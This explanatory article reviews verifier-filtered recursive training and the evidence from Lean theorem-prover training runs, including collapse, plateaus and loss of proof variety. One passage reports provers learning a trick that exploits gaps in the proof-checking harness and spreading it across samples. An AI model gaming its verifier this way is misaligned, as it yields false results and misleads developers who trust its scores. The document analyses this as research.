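After one round of generating, filtering and refitting, the expected squared error has three parts. Synthetic variance comes from the randomness of the generated samples and shrinks as their number grows. Verification variance is the chance error from the first model that remains after the filter removes samples that fit θc badly. Verification bias is the systematic pull towards θc and away from θ*. The round improves the model if the filter removes more variance than it adds bias. A moderately accurate verifier can therefore help a model trained on little data but harm one that is already good.

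Over many rounds, the pull repeats. Unfiltered retraining leaves the estimate where it was, apart from random noise, because the average of the generated data equals the current estimate. With the filter, each round moves the estimate closer to θc by at least a constant factor ρ < 1. Mathematicians call such a map a contraction, and repeating it leads to a single fixed point. Yi and colleagues prove the bound

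E‖θₖ − θc‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ₀ − θc‖² + a noise term,

where θₖ is the estimate after k rounds. The noise term vanishes if the number of accepted samples per round grows without limit. The estimate then converges to θc, which they call the verifier's "knowledge center", wherever it started.

A case with one parameter shows how this works. Let the model generate numbers from a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1, and let the verifier accept any number within a distance w of zero. The next model's mean is the average of the accepted numbers, and the supply of numbers is unlimited. Starting from m = 1, the means are:

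| Verifier | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accepts within 2 of zero | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Accepts within 1 of zero | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |

Both verifiers lead to zero, but the stricter one gets there faster. If the true value is 0.3, the error with the stricter verifier drops from 0.70 to 0.02 in the first round, then rises to 0.22 in the second and approaches 0.30. The final model is better than the starting model but worse than the model after one round. The acceptance rate rises throughout, from 48% to 66% to 68%, so a developer who tracked only that rate would think the model was improving steadily.

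Yi and colleagues distinguish three outcomes, depending on the verifier's bias. An unbiased verifier leads to the truth, a slightly biased one gives early gains that level off or reverse, and a strongly biased one leaves the model worse than it started. Even a perfect verifier with unlimited samples needs several rounds, since one round removes only part of the first model's error.

The researchers tested these predictions on images of handwritten digits, starting with a generator trained on only 500 real images. The verifier was a second network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each round, it picked the most realistic 10% of the generated images of each digit. The researchers scored the generator by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. Without filtering, the images degraded severely. With the strongest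 verifier, the best run reached an FID of 21.17 after 40 rounds, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images.

The generator came fairly close to the full-data result, though it trained on no more than 500 real images. But the strongest verifier had trained on all 60,000, so information from the other images could reach the generator through its verdicts. Verifiers trained on fewer real images gave smaller gains, and with the weakest, the generator's performance plateaued early or declined. Yi and colleagues attribute the plateau in the best runs partly to the small starting set and partly to the verifier, which rejected unusual digit styles more often than common ones.

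In an experiment on news summaries, SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, was first fine-tuned on an eighth of a training set. In each of 15 rounds, it summarized the training articles and then trained on the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with human ones. Its score rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while a model trained without this filter stayed near its initial score. The verifier's information came from the human summaries.

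Other models have a similar requirement that batches grow. In *Spend Wisely*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) prove that if every round trains on the same number n₀ of accepted samples, then with probability at least 1/4 the final reward falls short of the best possible by at least a constant divided by √n₀, because the random noise from each new batch doesn't shrink. If the batches grow, the reward converges to the optimum, and exponential growth is the most efficient schedule in the worst case. This result applies to loops that train only on each round's new samples. Provers such as Goedel-Prover keep proofs from earlier rounds, so their training set grows anyway, although the older proofs come from weaker models.

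### Too little variation to select from

A filter can only select from the samples a model produces. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) examines how much this limits improvement. Sheen and Zhou again use linear regression, but their verifier has access to the true answers and accepts a generated answer if it lies within a tolerance δ of the truth. The model adds random noise of size σ to its predictions, and they compare this noise to the sampling temperature of a language model.

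A model with d coefficients fitted to n real samples has an error of order d/n. Retraining it on m generated samples without a filter keeps that error and adds another of order dσ²/m, where σ is the noise level, so it can only make the model worse. With a filter of tolerance δ and enough accepted samples, the inherited error is multiplied by a factor of order (δ/σ)⁴. A tolerance of half the noise level would cut it to a sixteenth, up to a constant factor.

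This gain depends on having noise to select from. When σ is smaller than δ, and both are smaller than the original error, the inherited error stays at order d/n even though the verifier judges every sample exactly. If the model's answers barely vary, nearly all of them fail on inputs where the model is wrong, and the ones that pass on other inputs repeat what it would have predicted anyway. Too much noise also raises the error, so the error is lowest at an intermediate noise level. When retraining updates only some of the coefficients, as many low-compute fine-tuning methods do, tightening the tolerance first lowers the error and then raises it, partly because too few samples pass.

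The filter also changes which inputs remain. Yi and colleagues avoid this by fixing the inputs and collecting the same number of accepted samples for each direction. Sheen and Zhou draw the inputs at random and find that, with little noise, the accepted ones are mostly those on which the model already did well. The same bias occurs in theorem proving. A model that makes 100 attempts at each of two theorems, with success rates of 50% and 1%, will contribute about 50 proofs of the easy one and about one of the hard one. Goedel-Prover corrects this imbalance by keeping only one passing proof per statement, but no rule for choosing among accepted proofs can include a theorem that has none.

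### Help from outside on unsolved problems

*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) focuses on problems the model fails to solve. It assumes a perfect quality check and adds a second, much weaker source of answers. In each round, the model makes k attempts at every problem, and the check keeps the correct ones. Problems without a correct attempt go to the outside source, which answers at least a fraction β of them correctly. Its answers enter the training data unchecked, with a small total weight α.

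The unchecked mistakes do surprisingly little damage. Once the source has supplied a correct answer to a problem, the next model reproduces it some of the time. Repeated sampling then finds it, the check confirms it, and the confirmed copies accumulate until they outweigh the earlier mistakes. Amin and colleagues prove that the final model gives a wrong answer with probability at most ε, except in rare unlucky runs, after

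T ≥ ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

rounds, provided that k is at least (2 ln T + ln N)/β for N problems. If the source is right about one problem in ten, and α and ε are both 1%, then 74 rounds suffice. With 7,000 problems, the model needs about 175 attempts at each per round.

Both α and β must be above zero. If a model starts out with no chance of solving a problem, a perfect check rejects all of the model's attempts, and neither the model nor the check gives any hint of the answer.

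A β of one in ten is harder for the source to meet than it sounds, because the source must meet it in every round and the remaining problems get harder. Amin and colleagues concede that people who can answer the easiest tenth of a set may be able to answer a much smaller share of the rest. But they argue that people can also correct an improved model's near misses, which takes less skill than solving the problem from scratch.

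They ran five rounds with Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short Python programs (MBPP). The table gives the percentage solved.

| Training | GSM8K, test problems | MBPP, test problems | MBPP, training problems, 1 attempt | MBPP, training problems, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 27.4 | 22.7 | 69.8 |
| Own answers, no filter | 15.3 | 19.4 | 22.7 | 39.6 |
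| Own answers, filter only | 37.1 | 32.0 | 62.6 | 69.0 |
| Filter plus outside source | 44.6 | 32.8 | 69.0 | 84.0 |

On GSM8K, filtering alone did about as well as one round of training on human solutions, which gave a score of 36.9%. On the programming problems used for training, filtering nearly tripled the success rate of single attempts but barely changed the share solved within 32 attempts. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve. Adding the outside source let it solve more of the training problems, but made little difference on the MBPP test problems, perhaps because there were only 374 training problems.

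The outside source in these experiments was the original Gemma model, which is more similar to the current model than the theory suggests. It had a fixed budget of attempts, concentrated on problems that the current model had failed. In the version shown in the table, the experimenters kept any correct answers it produced. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra search on hard problems rather than new knowledge.

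### Filtering by the model's own confidence

In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that errors grow exponentially in recursive training without enough real data. They prove that a model can prevent this by keeping only the outputs in which it has high confidence, even when all of the training data is generated. This result is unexpected if a verifier works by bringing in information, because a model that filters its own output should then gain nothing.

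The two results are compatible because stability is a weaker goal than improvement. According to Sumit and colleagues, the method scores several candidate answers with the fixed base model. That model was trained on real data and does not change from round to round, so it can limit drift. It would be what Yi and colleagues call the verifier's centre, and later models should stay near it without surpassing it. This is consistent with the results of Nakamura and colleagues, whose perplexity filter at best preserved the original test scores.

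A looser version of the idea, filtering answers by the model's own confidence, did worse. Sumit and colleagues trained a model on the half of its answers in which it was most confident, and compared this with training on a random half. After five rounds, accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test was almost the same, at 56.2% and 56.4%. Both models started out calibrated, but the one trained on its most confident answers became overconfident by 4.6 percentage points, while the other stayed within half a point. The researchers did only one run with the confidence filter and present the result as a warning.

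An outside verifier can also narrow the data if it has access to too little of the target data. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider verifiers that each have only a small, biased slice of that data, as can happen when members of a healthcare consortium keep their records separate. Such a verifier tends to select samples that resemble its own slice, which can speed up the collapse it was meant to prevent.

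### How well a proof checker fits the assumptions

If a correct proof is one that proves its formal statement, Lean's kernel comes very close to the ideal case of φ = 1 and ψ = 0. It rejects a correct proof only when checking exceeds a time or memory limit, and accepts a false one only because of a bug. This is probably the most important theoretical difference between provers and the other systems described here. Developers can therefore train on problems where 999 attempts in 1,000 fail without filling the training set with errors. The kernel also isn't biased toward particular areas of mathematics in the way that a network trained on 500 digits is biased toward particular digits.

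When we judge outputs against the informal problem, ψ is no longer zero, because some formal statements don't faithfully express that problem and the harness has gaps. The theory's assumptions matter more in this case.

Feng and colleagues assume that the verdict on one sample is independent of the verdicts on the others. This assumption fails for attempts at the same problem, because they share a formal statement. If that statement is unfaithful to the problem, every accepted proof of it is a false acceptance, and drawing 10,000 more attempts doesn't average out the error.

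Their theorem also treats ψ as a fixed number, which is reasonable for a single round. Over several rounds, ψ is an average over whatever wrong samples the current model happens to write, and training changes what it writes. Return to the prover whose attempts are wrong 99.5% of the time, with a ψ of 1%. That 1% could arise in two ways. Every wrong sample might have a 1% chance of slipping through, or 1% of wrong samples might use a trick that always works. In the first round the two cases look identical. If each new model reproduces the accepted mixture exactly, they then part ways:

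| Wrong samples among those accepted | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each wrong sample has a 1% chance of passing | 67% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 1% of wrong samples always pass | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Repeated filtering removes a verifier's random mistakes, because a wrong sample stays in the data only if the verifier wrongly accepts it every time. Systematic mistakes remain, since the verifier accepts the same kinds of wrong samples in every round. Proof checkers are deterministic programs, so any mistakes they make are likely to be systematic.

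Exact imitation is also an optimistic assumption. A trick that exploits the harness may work on every problem, including those for which the model produces no correct proof, where all accepted samples use the trick. The model can then learn it as a general method and use it in a growing share of samples, as has happened in training runs. Training on accepted samples raises acceptance on average, so the generator adapts to the verifier even though nobody intends it to.

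The generator also adapts in the regression model of Yi and colleagues, but the damage is bounded. They assume that the true coefficients lie within distance r of the verifier's centre, so a model that converges to the centre ends up no further than r from the truth. A harness with a gap has no comparable bound. It accepts valid proofs and possibly files that have nothing to do with the problem, and it gives both the full reward. Theory predicts only that training on rewards moves a model towards the outputs that earn the most.

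The remaining assumption in Amin and colleagues' theory is that an outside source supplies answers to the problems the model cannot solve. The human proofs that AlphaProof trained on are correct but mostly establish other theorems. They would not help the learner in the theory, which learns nothing about one problem from another. Real provers can learn this way, since AlphaProof's scores rose on problems kept out of training. A proof of one theorem can therefore make a first correct proof of another more likely, and with enough attempts the checker can then identify one.

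## Provers trained on their own proofs of problems set by people

In most prover training, people supply the problems and the model writes the proofs. The problems come from contests, textbooks and Mathlib, and a model usually translates them into Lean. At least six such runs since 2022 have ended with a stronger prover than they started with. These runs are the main evidence that a proof checker protects recursive training from decline, but most also had other protections.

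### Scores over successive rounds

OpenAI researchers described an early run in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on human proof steps from Mathlib, then had it search for its own proofs of about 25,000 Mathlib theorems. After each round, they fine-tuned the original pretrained model again on the human steps plus every distinct step from the successful searches so far. Over eight rounds, the success rate of a single search on held-out Mathlib theorems rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. By the end, generated data made up more than 90% of the training set.

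Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, moved from library theorems to contest problems and exercises. They collected 869,659 problems from the web, translated them into Lean and kept 712,073 formal statements after filtering. The same 7-billion-parameter model translated the problems and wrote the proofs. They tested it on the test half of miniF2F, which has 244 problems from school exercises and competitions. With 128 attempts per problem, the initial prover solved 34.0%, and the next four versions solved 39.3%, 41.4%, 45.1% and 46.3%. The last gain was about three problems. Xin and colleagues planned to stop when gains became marginal. They also repeated the translation in every round, so the scores reflect changes in the training statements as well as the proofs.

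The first version of *Goedel-Prover* went through eight rounds of training and improved fairly steadily. Its final model solved 57.6% of miniF2F problems with 32 attempts at each, compared with 50.0% for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, which wrote the first batch of proofs.

AlphaProof's search programs look for proofs while training continues from the latest parameters, so there are no separate rounds. The main phase used as much computing as 4,000 of Google's chips running for 20 days. Hubert and colleagues also report that the final model solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, with 300 search simulations per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

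In *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), researchers at ByteDance also trained continuously. Their prover writes one lemma at a time, sends it to Lean, and can search Mathlib or run Python code along the way. It earns +1 for a complete proof that Lean accepts and −1 otherwise. Over more than 1,000 training steps, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. Its success rate also rose on 200 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of undergraduate competition problems. The trained model solved 359 of the 660 problems then in the benchmark, compared with 331 for its predecessor, whose search used much more computation. This total may be slightly too high, because the researchers seem to have chosen the best version of the model by its score on 200 of the same problems.

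*Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) combined the two approaches. It fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters in three stages, then applied one pass of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote the first proofs. Its largest version, with 671 billion parameters, solved 82.4% of miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem. The new 8-billion-parameter model solved 84.6% and the 32-billion-parameter model solved 88.1%, so both outperformed the prover that supplied their first proofs.

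The six runs differ in what they kept from earlier training:

| Run | Starting model | Rounds | Each round starts from | Data kept | Human proofs in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | 774M model fine-tuned on Mathlib | 8 | Starting model | Distinct steps from all rounds | Every round |
| DeepSeek-Prover | DeepSeekMath-Base 7B | 4 after the first | Apparently the latest model | Accepted proofs and disproofs | None described |
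| AlphaProof | 3B model fine-tuned on Mathlib | Continuous | Latest model | Up to 60 million steps from its own proofs and disproofs | 10% throughout |
| Goedel-Prover | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base | 8 | Starting model | One accepted proof per statement | From round 6 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 3 stages, then reinforcement learning | In later stages, the previous model averaged with the base model | Accepted proofs with their reasoning | None described |
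| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Seed-Prover 1.0, fine-tuned to use tools | Continuous | Latest model | Scores of successes and failures | None described |

After a stage of training Goedel-Prover-V2, Lin and colleagues replaced each parameter with a weighted average of its new value and its value in the base model, which works as a partial restart.

### How a list of problems runs out

When the list of statements stays the same, progress soon slows. *Goedel-Prover* gives the number of translated statements at each round and how many of them had a proof:

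| Round | Translated statements | Solved so far | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 270,000 | 161,200 | 60% |
| 4 | 882,000 | 425,800 | 48% |
| 5 | 882,000 | 436,500 | 49% |
| 6 | 882,000 | 443,200 | 50% |
| 7 | 1,640,000 | 887,700 | 54% |
| 8 | 1,640,000 | 915,700 | 56% |

From round 4 to round 6, the list did not change, and the number of solved statements grew by only 2.5% and then 1.5%. Some of that growth would have happened without any learning, because the count is cumulative and every round adds 16 attempts per statement. A model that never improves and solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 15% chance of finding a proof within 16 attempts and a 38% chance within 48.

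The number of solved statements doubled in round 7, when the developers added the output of a second translation model. This is less impressive than it looks, because most of the new statements were second versions of old problems. The developers had about 928,000 problems in ordinary language. The earlier list already covered nearly all of them, and 760,000 ended up with one version from each translation model.

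A second translation of the same problem can still be useful. For one question about an even function, the prover succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts on one translation and in none of 16 on the other, which gave the definition of "even" a new name. Training on both translators' statements gave a miniF2F score of 57.6%, compared with 56.5% and 56.2% when training on only one translator's statements.

A fixed list loses useful problems at both ends. In expert iteration, a problem that the model always solves adds a proof much like those it already writes, and a problem it never solves adds nothing. Reinforcement learning with group scoring, as described earlier for Leanabell-Prover, needs a mixture of passes and failures. If each attempt passes with probability p, a group of 32 attempts contains both with probability

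1 − p³² − (1 − p)³².

This is almost 100% for p = 50%, but 28% for p = 1% or 99%, and 3% for p = 0.1% or 99.9%. As the prover learns to solve the easier problems reliably, they stop contributing to training.

Developers therefore concentrate on problems in between. The supplement by Hubert and colleagues lists the weights AlphaProof used to choose problems. A problem classed as "interesting", presumably one that the system could prove only some of the time, had a weight of 1. An undecided problem had a weight of 0.1, a fully proved one 0.001, and a disproved one 0. Each failure on a problem also raised its search budget by 17%, from 250 simulations to a limit of 16,000 after about 27 failures.

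According to *Seed-Prover 1.5*, before reinforcement learning began, the ByteDance team removed from its list the problems that the fine-tuned starting model proved more than three times in a trial, along with those it could not prove under any prompt. Training accuracy therefore rose from 50% to 90% on problems that the starting model could already prove under at least one prompt. This rise mainly measures how reliably the model proves such problems. The PutnamBench scores are better evidence of whether it learned to prove problems it previously could not. By the end of training, most of the list had become easy for the model, and the researchers left collecting more data with the trained model to future work.

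Hard problems often remain unsolved because they were mistranslated, which training can't fix. Lin and colleagues report that people examined a sample of unsolved statements from the first Goedel-Prover's list and found more than 80% of them mistranslated. Many mistranslated statements are false, so they can't be proved. Xin and colleagues found that at least 20% of their statements were incorrect even after filtering. They searched for a proof of each statement and of its negation at the same time, and stopped when either search succeeded. A disproof still adds training data, but it shows only that the statement is false.

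Correct statements can also be too hard for the prover. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* used 327 textbook exercises and similar problems, translated by hand, and its prover solved only 100. The prover did better with a more gradual range of difficulty. The team generated 5,600 inequalities at seven levels of difficulty and supplied human proofs for 100 separate easy ones. The prover eventually solved six of the 800 hardest when it was retrained between rounds, but none without retraining, however many attempts it made.

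Adding more data of the same kind also brings diminishing returns. When Xin and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 generated proofs, the miniF2F score rose by 7.8 points, but increasing it from 1 million to 8 million added only 2.1 points. Goedel-Prover-V2 relied partly on new statements that a language model wrote as easier or harder variants of existing problems. Other systems, such as STP, generate their own statements.

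### Human proofs and proofs from other models

Human proofs were part of AlphaProof's training throughout, but for its first five rounds Goedel-Prover trained only on machine-written proofs, mostly of competition-style problems. From the sixth round, the developers added 104,000 proofs from Mathlib. These made up 18% of the training proofs in that round and 10% by the eighth, as the generated set grew.

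*Goedel-Prover* compares two versions of the sixth-round model, one trained with the Mathlib proofs and one without. The table also includes the prover that wrote the first batch of proofs. NuminaTest is a held-out sample of the project's own translated problems, and ProofNet is mostly exercises from university textbooks.

| Prover | miniF2F | NuminaTest | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 53.6% | 16.0% |
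| Round 6, generated proofs only | 56.6% | 59.2% | 13.3% |
| Round 6, with Mathlib proofs | 54.1% | 58.8% | 15.6% |

The model trained only on generated proofs was better than the earlier prover at competition problems (miniF2F) but worse at textbook mathematics (ProofNet). Lean had accepted every proof in the model's training set. Adding human proofs recovered most of the loss on ProofNet but lowered the miniF2F score.

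The difference on ProofNet is small, at most ten problems, but across rounds and training settings, models that did better on the competition-style sets tended to do worse on ProofNet. The likely cause is the choice of training problems, since the earlier prover had trained on Mathlib and the sixth-round model in this comparison had not. Repeated training on generated proofs may not have caused the loss, but a developer who tracked only miniF2F would have missed it.

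Human proofs aren't always the better training data. Xin and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model separately on Mathlib alone and on generated proofs of their translated problems. With 128 attempts, the model trained on Mathlib solved 31.2% of the miniF2F test problems, the one trained on generated proofs solved 42.6%, and the base model solved 27.5%. The generated set was 13 times as large and much closer in style to the benchmark, so the comparison mostly shows the value of many relevant problems.

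Several runs also trained on proofs from other provers. Both Goedel-Provers learned their first proofs from a DeepSeek model, and the second also used that model's largest version to produce examples of corrected proofs. Part of the later models' success therefore came from knowledge that another model already had, so these are not pure cases of a model learning from its own output. The DeepSeek proofs resemble the outside source in the theory of Amin and colleagues, except that Lean checks them too.

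### The missing control

To find out whether checking prevented collapse, researchers would need to train two copies of a prover on the same statements, with equal numbers of proofs and rounds. One copy would train only on proofs that Lean accepts, and the other on a random sample of all its attempts. None of the main comparisons in the six runs includes a copy trained on unchecked attempts.

The comparisons they do include test other things. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* compares its retrained provers with a second loop that kept sampling proofs without retraining. The retrained provers solved more problems, even after adjustment for the extra computing that retraining used. This shows that training on accepted proofs helps, but it doesn't show what effect training on rejected ones would have had.

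Xin and colleagues varied the quality of the statements by training one model on proofs of statements that their scoring model had rated highly and another on an equal amount of data from low-rated statements. The first solved 42.6% of miniF2F and the second 38.1%, although Lean had accepted the proofs in both sets. Lin and colleagues removed Lean's error messages while their finished prover was correcting its mistakes, and its score fell. This tested Lean as a guide for solving problems, not as a filter on training data.

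AlphaProof and Seed-Prover 1.5 improved without going back to a base model, so restarts don't seem essential. Goedel-Prover improved for several rounds without human proofs in its training set, so human proofs don't seem essential either. Checking by Lean is the only one of these protections that all six runs shared, so we can't tell from them what would have happened without it.

Without the checker, the provers would probably have done badly. After six rounds, Goedel-Prover still had no accepted proof for about half of its translated statements. If its developers had kept a random attempt for every statement, more than half of the training proofs would have been wrong. The closest experiment outside theorem proving is the school mathematics test by Amin and colleagues described earlier, in which a model got worse when it trained on all its own answers and better when a filter kept only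 the correct ones. So it seems reasonable to credit the checker with much of the provers' improvement.

It is less certain that the checker also prevented a collapse. Without it, Goedel-Prover would still have started each round from the same base model and kept its earlier proofs, and both practices limit decline. Its performance might have stayed low instead of getting steadily worse. An experiment could settle this by removing the checker, the restarts and the old data one at a time.

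Checking was also not enough to keep the OpenAI run stable. Lean accepts a valid proof step however often it appears, so the researchers removed duplicate steps across all rounds, which they found important for stability.

Stronger results since then have not settled the question. In late 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of major open problems. These proofs are evidence of the systems' capability, but they don't reveal how the developers made the training data.

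### What rising scores can miss

A benchmark score measures how many problems a prover solves, not how many different proofs it finds. A prover that writes the same correct proof 32 times gets the same pass@32 on that problem as one that writes 32 different correct proofs. So a rise in pass@k at a single value of k is weak evidence that the prover's proofs are still varied.

Scores at several values of k are more informative, because a prover that has lost alternative proofs should gain less from extra attempts. Late in the training of Goedel-Prover-V2, pass@1 rose while pass@32 fell, and Lin and colleagues averaged the model with its base version to counter this. The first Goedel-Prover had a milder form of this problem when its developers added reinforcement learning. Pass@32 on miniF2F rose from 57.5% to 60.5%, but pass@3200 rose only from 62.7% to 63.1%. During that training, the average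 reward kept increasing after the share of problems solved within 16 attempts had levelled off.

The early OpenAI run had more favourable results. Its eight rounds on Mathlib theorems raised the held-out score by 6.3 points with one attempt, 4.4 with eight and 3.8 with 64. Training on the wider collection of problems raised the score on miniF2F's validation half by 5.1 points with one attempt and 6.1 with 64. The prover evidently became more reliable without losing the ability to solve harder problems, at least within 64 attempts. AlphaProof's results also suggest that training extended the range of problems it could solve, since its early versions could not match the final one by searching longer. Neither result shows how many different proofs the models could still write for a problem.

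Some benchmarks are now too easy to show any of this. According to leaderboard figures in *Numina Fuse* (2026), at least five provers had solved all 672 Lean problems in PutnamBench by September 2026. A full score cannot rise, and a prover could lose many of its alternative proofs and still solve every problem.

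## Loss of variety among correct proofs

Correctness and variety are separate properties. A prover could repeat one of the two proofs given earlier for the small Lean theorem or alternate between them, and Lean would accept every attempt.

The difference matters for problems that the prover rarely solves. If the only approach that works on a problem turns up once in a thousand attempts, a prover that loses that approach can no longer solve the problem or learn from it.

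### What an ideal filter preserves

After an ideal update, the new model would exactly match the distribution of accepted proofs described earlier. If the old model writes proof y with probability π(y), and v(y) is 1 for an accepted proof and 0 otherwise, that distribution is

p(y) = π(y)v(y)/Z, where Z = Σ π(y)v(y).

Z is the current acceptance rate. For two correct proofs, v is 1 and Z is the same, so both cancel:

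p(y₁)/p(y₂) = π(y₁)/π(y₂).

Suppose a prover writes a correct proof by induction in 20% of its attempts and a correct proof by substitution in 2%, and fails in the other 78%. An ideal update on only the correct proofs raises these shares to 90.9% and 9.1%, still ten to one. Filtering again changes nothing, because every attempt already passes. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) note in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that this distribution is the closest to the original model of all those that produce only correct answers. The ideal update can't lower pass@k on any problem, so if a prover trained on checked proofs loses variety, the cause must be some departure from that update.

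### Why real training narrows the choice

Developers train on a finite sample of proofs, so rare methods can disappear by chance. If 2% of correct proofs use a method, a random sample of 32 has about a 52% chance (0.98³²) of missing it. If each new model used methods in the same proportions as the latest 32 accepted proofs, the chance that two random correct proofs use different methods would fall by an average of 1/32 of its value per round, halving in about 22 rounds. A perfect checker would not prevent this loss, which comes from finite sampling, as does the shrinking variance calculated earlier. Real provers should lose variety more slowly because they also learn from other problems.

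The rule for choosing which proofs to keep also affects variety. Goedel-Prover kept one random passing proof per statement. For a method used in 2% of passing proofs, this removes it from the data for most statements but leaves its share of the whole training set near 2%. Keeping the shortest proof instead would remove the method wherever another method gave a shorter proof. Removing duplicates increases the share of rare proofs. If 31 of 32 accepted proofs for a statement are identical, the other one goes from 3% of that statement's data to half.

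Reinforcement learning adds a bias of its own. Its objective J counts only the total probability of correct proofs, 22% in the example, however that total is divided. But the route to a higher total favours common proofs. In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable score for each possible answer, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The slope of J with respect to the score of answer y is then

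π(y)(R(y) − J).

Induction's score therefore rises ten times as fast as substitution's at the start. If all failures count as a single answer, substitution's share of the correct proofs falls from 9.1% to 5.3% when half of the attempts pass, to 1.9% when 90% pass, and to 0.6% when 99% pass. The calculation uses exact averages, so this decline isn't caused by chance in sampling. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure toward less variety to the objective itself.

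Many developers penalize the model for moving away from the starting model, with a penalty of strength β. The best possible model under this penalty has probabilities proportional to π(y)·exp(v(y)/β). Every correct proof gains the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same, and as β shrinks to zero the optimum approaches the ideal filter. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore blame the way training approaches the target rather than the target itself. This training minimizes the reverse KL divergence, a measure of mismatch that heavily penalizes writing wrong proofs but only lightly penalizes leaving out correct ones. The forward KL divergence does the opposite. Minimizing either would give the same result if the model could match the target exactly, but real models can't. Some developers set β to zero, which removes the penalty and the protection it provides.

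### Repeated selection when rewards are equal

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a loop in which people choose the training data. Image services often show a user several pictures and keep the one the user picks. In the paper's version, a person sees K samples and picks sample x with probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where r(x) is a reward that stands for the person's taste. The next model trains only on the picks. When K is large, each round multiplies the probability of x by exp(r(x)) and rescales, so after t rounds

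pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x)·exp(t·r(x)).

If one picture's reward is 1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of about 22,000 in ten rounds. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the expected value of exp(r), where r is the reward, rises to its maximum and that the variance of exp(r) falls to zero. In the limit, the model produces only the highest-reward outputs, in their original relative proportions.

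An experiment tested this on a generator of small pictures in ten classes, keeping 2,500 of 50,000 generated images per round. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, the number of images per class also became increasingly unequal, although the reward was not tied to any particular class. Mixing in real images kept the classes roughly balanced.

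Lean gives every correct proof the same reward, so the highest-reward outputs are all the correct proofs. The limit in the theorem is then exactly the ideal filter, which keeps the original odds among correct proofs. The theorem therefore predicts no loss of diversity among them, although it is usually read as a warning about lost diversity. Ferbach and colleagues used such a tie in a test with points on a plane, giving every point within a fixed distance of a centre the same reward so that the model would not collapse to a single point.

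A reward can easily favour some correct proofs over others, though. AlphaProof's, for example, favours shorter ones. In Ferbach and colleagues' model, a reward difference of only 0.1 would multiply the odds of the higher-reward proof relative to the other by about 150 over 50 rounds. The theorem also assumes unlimited samples and a model that can represent any distribution, so it leaves out losses from sampling. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the analysis to preferences that change along with the model, which does not happen with a fixed version of Lean.

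### Rare proofs in Lean training

He, Fried and Welleck (2025) looked for this narrowing in a prover in *Rewarding the Unlikely*. They took a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 that had been fine-tuned on proofs but not yet trained by reinforcement learning, and trained it on 9,600 theorems with GRPO, the group-scoring method described earlier for Leanabell-Prover. On 200 held-out theorems, the trained model did much better than the starting model when both had up to 16 attempts, but worse when both had hundreds.

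To find out why, they ranked the correct proofs of each training problem by their probability under the starting model. Training usually raised the probability of the most likely proofs but almost never raised that of the least likely. The least likely proofs matter most for pass@k at large k. Raising a success rate of 1/2 by a fifth has no visible effect on pass@512, but the same relative increase on a problem with a success rate of 1/512 raises the chance of solving it in 512 attempts from 63% to 70%.

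Kruszewski and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the starting model overtook the GRPO model at about 16 attempts. GRPO had made many medium-difficulty problems easy, but the trained model found no correct proof in 256 attempts for some problems that the starting model could solve. On one problem they examined closely, the trained model wrote 16 identical proofs. Models that used a wider mix of tactics and cited lemmas generally had a higher pass@256 and a lower pass@1.

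### A plateau at 42 problems

*Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (Burton, 2026) reports a loss of variety in a prover. Burton ran the final, reinforcement-trained version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on the 244 test problems of miniF2F, comparing ordinary repeated sampling with a fixed schedule of 15 "tactic skeletons". One skeleton is empty, and each of the others makes the proof begin in a particular way, such as with "simp" or "intro". After 15 attempts, the schedule repeats with a short hint in words added.

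| Problems solved | 16 attempts | 32 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 38 | 42 | 42 |
| Tactic skeletons | 55 | 58 | 60 |

The second 32 ordinary samples solved nothing new. Over three runs with 16 attempts, skeletons raised the average from 36.7 to 49.0 problems.

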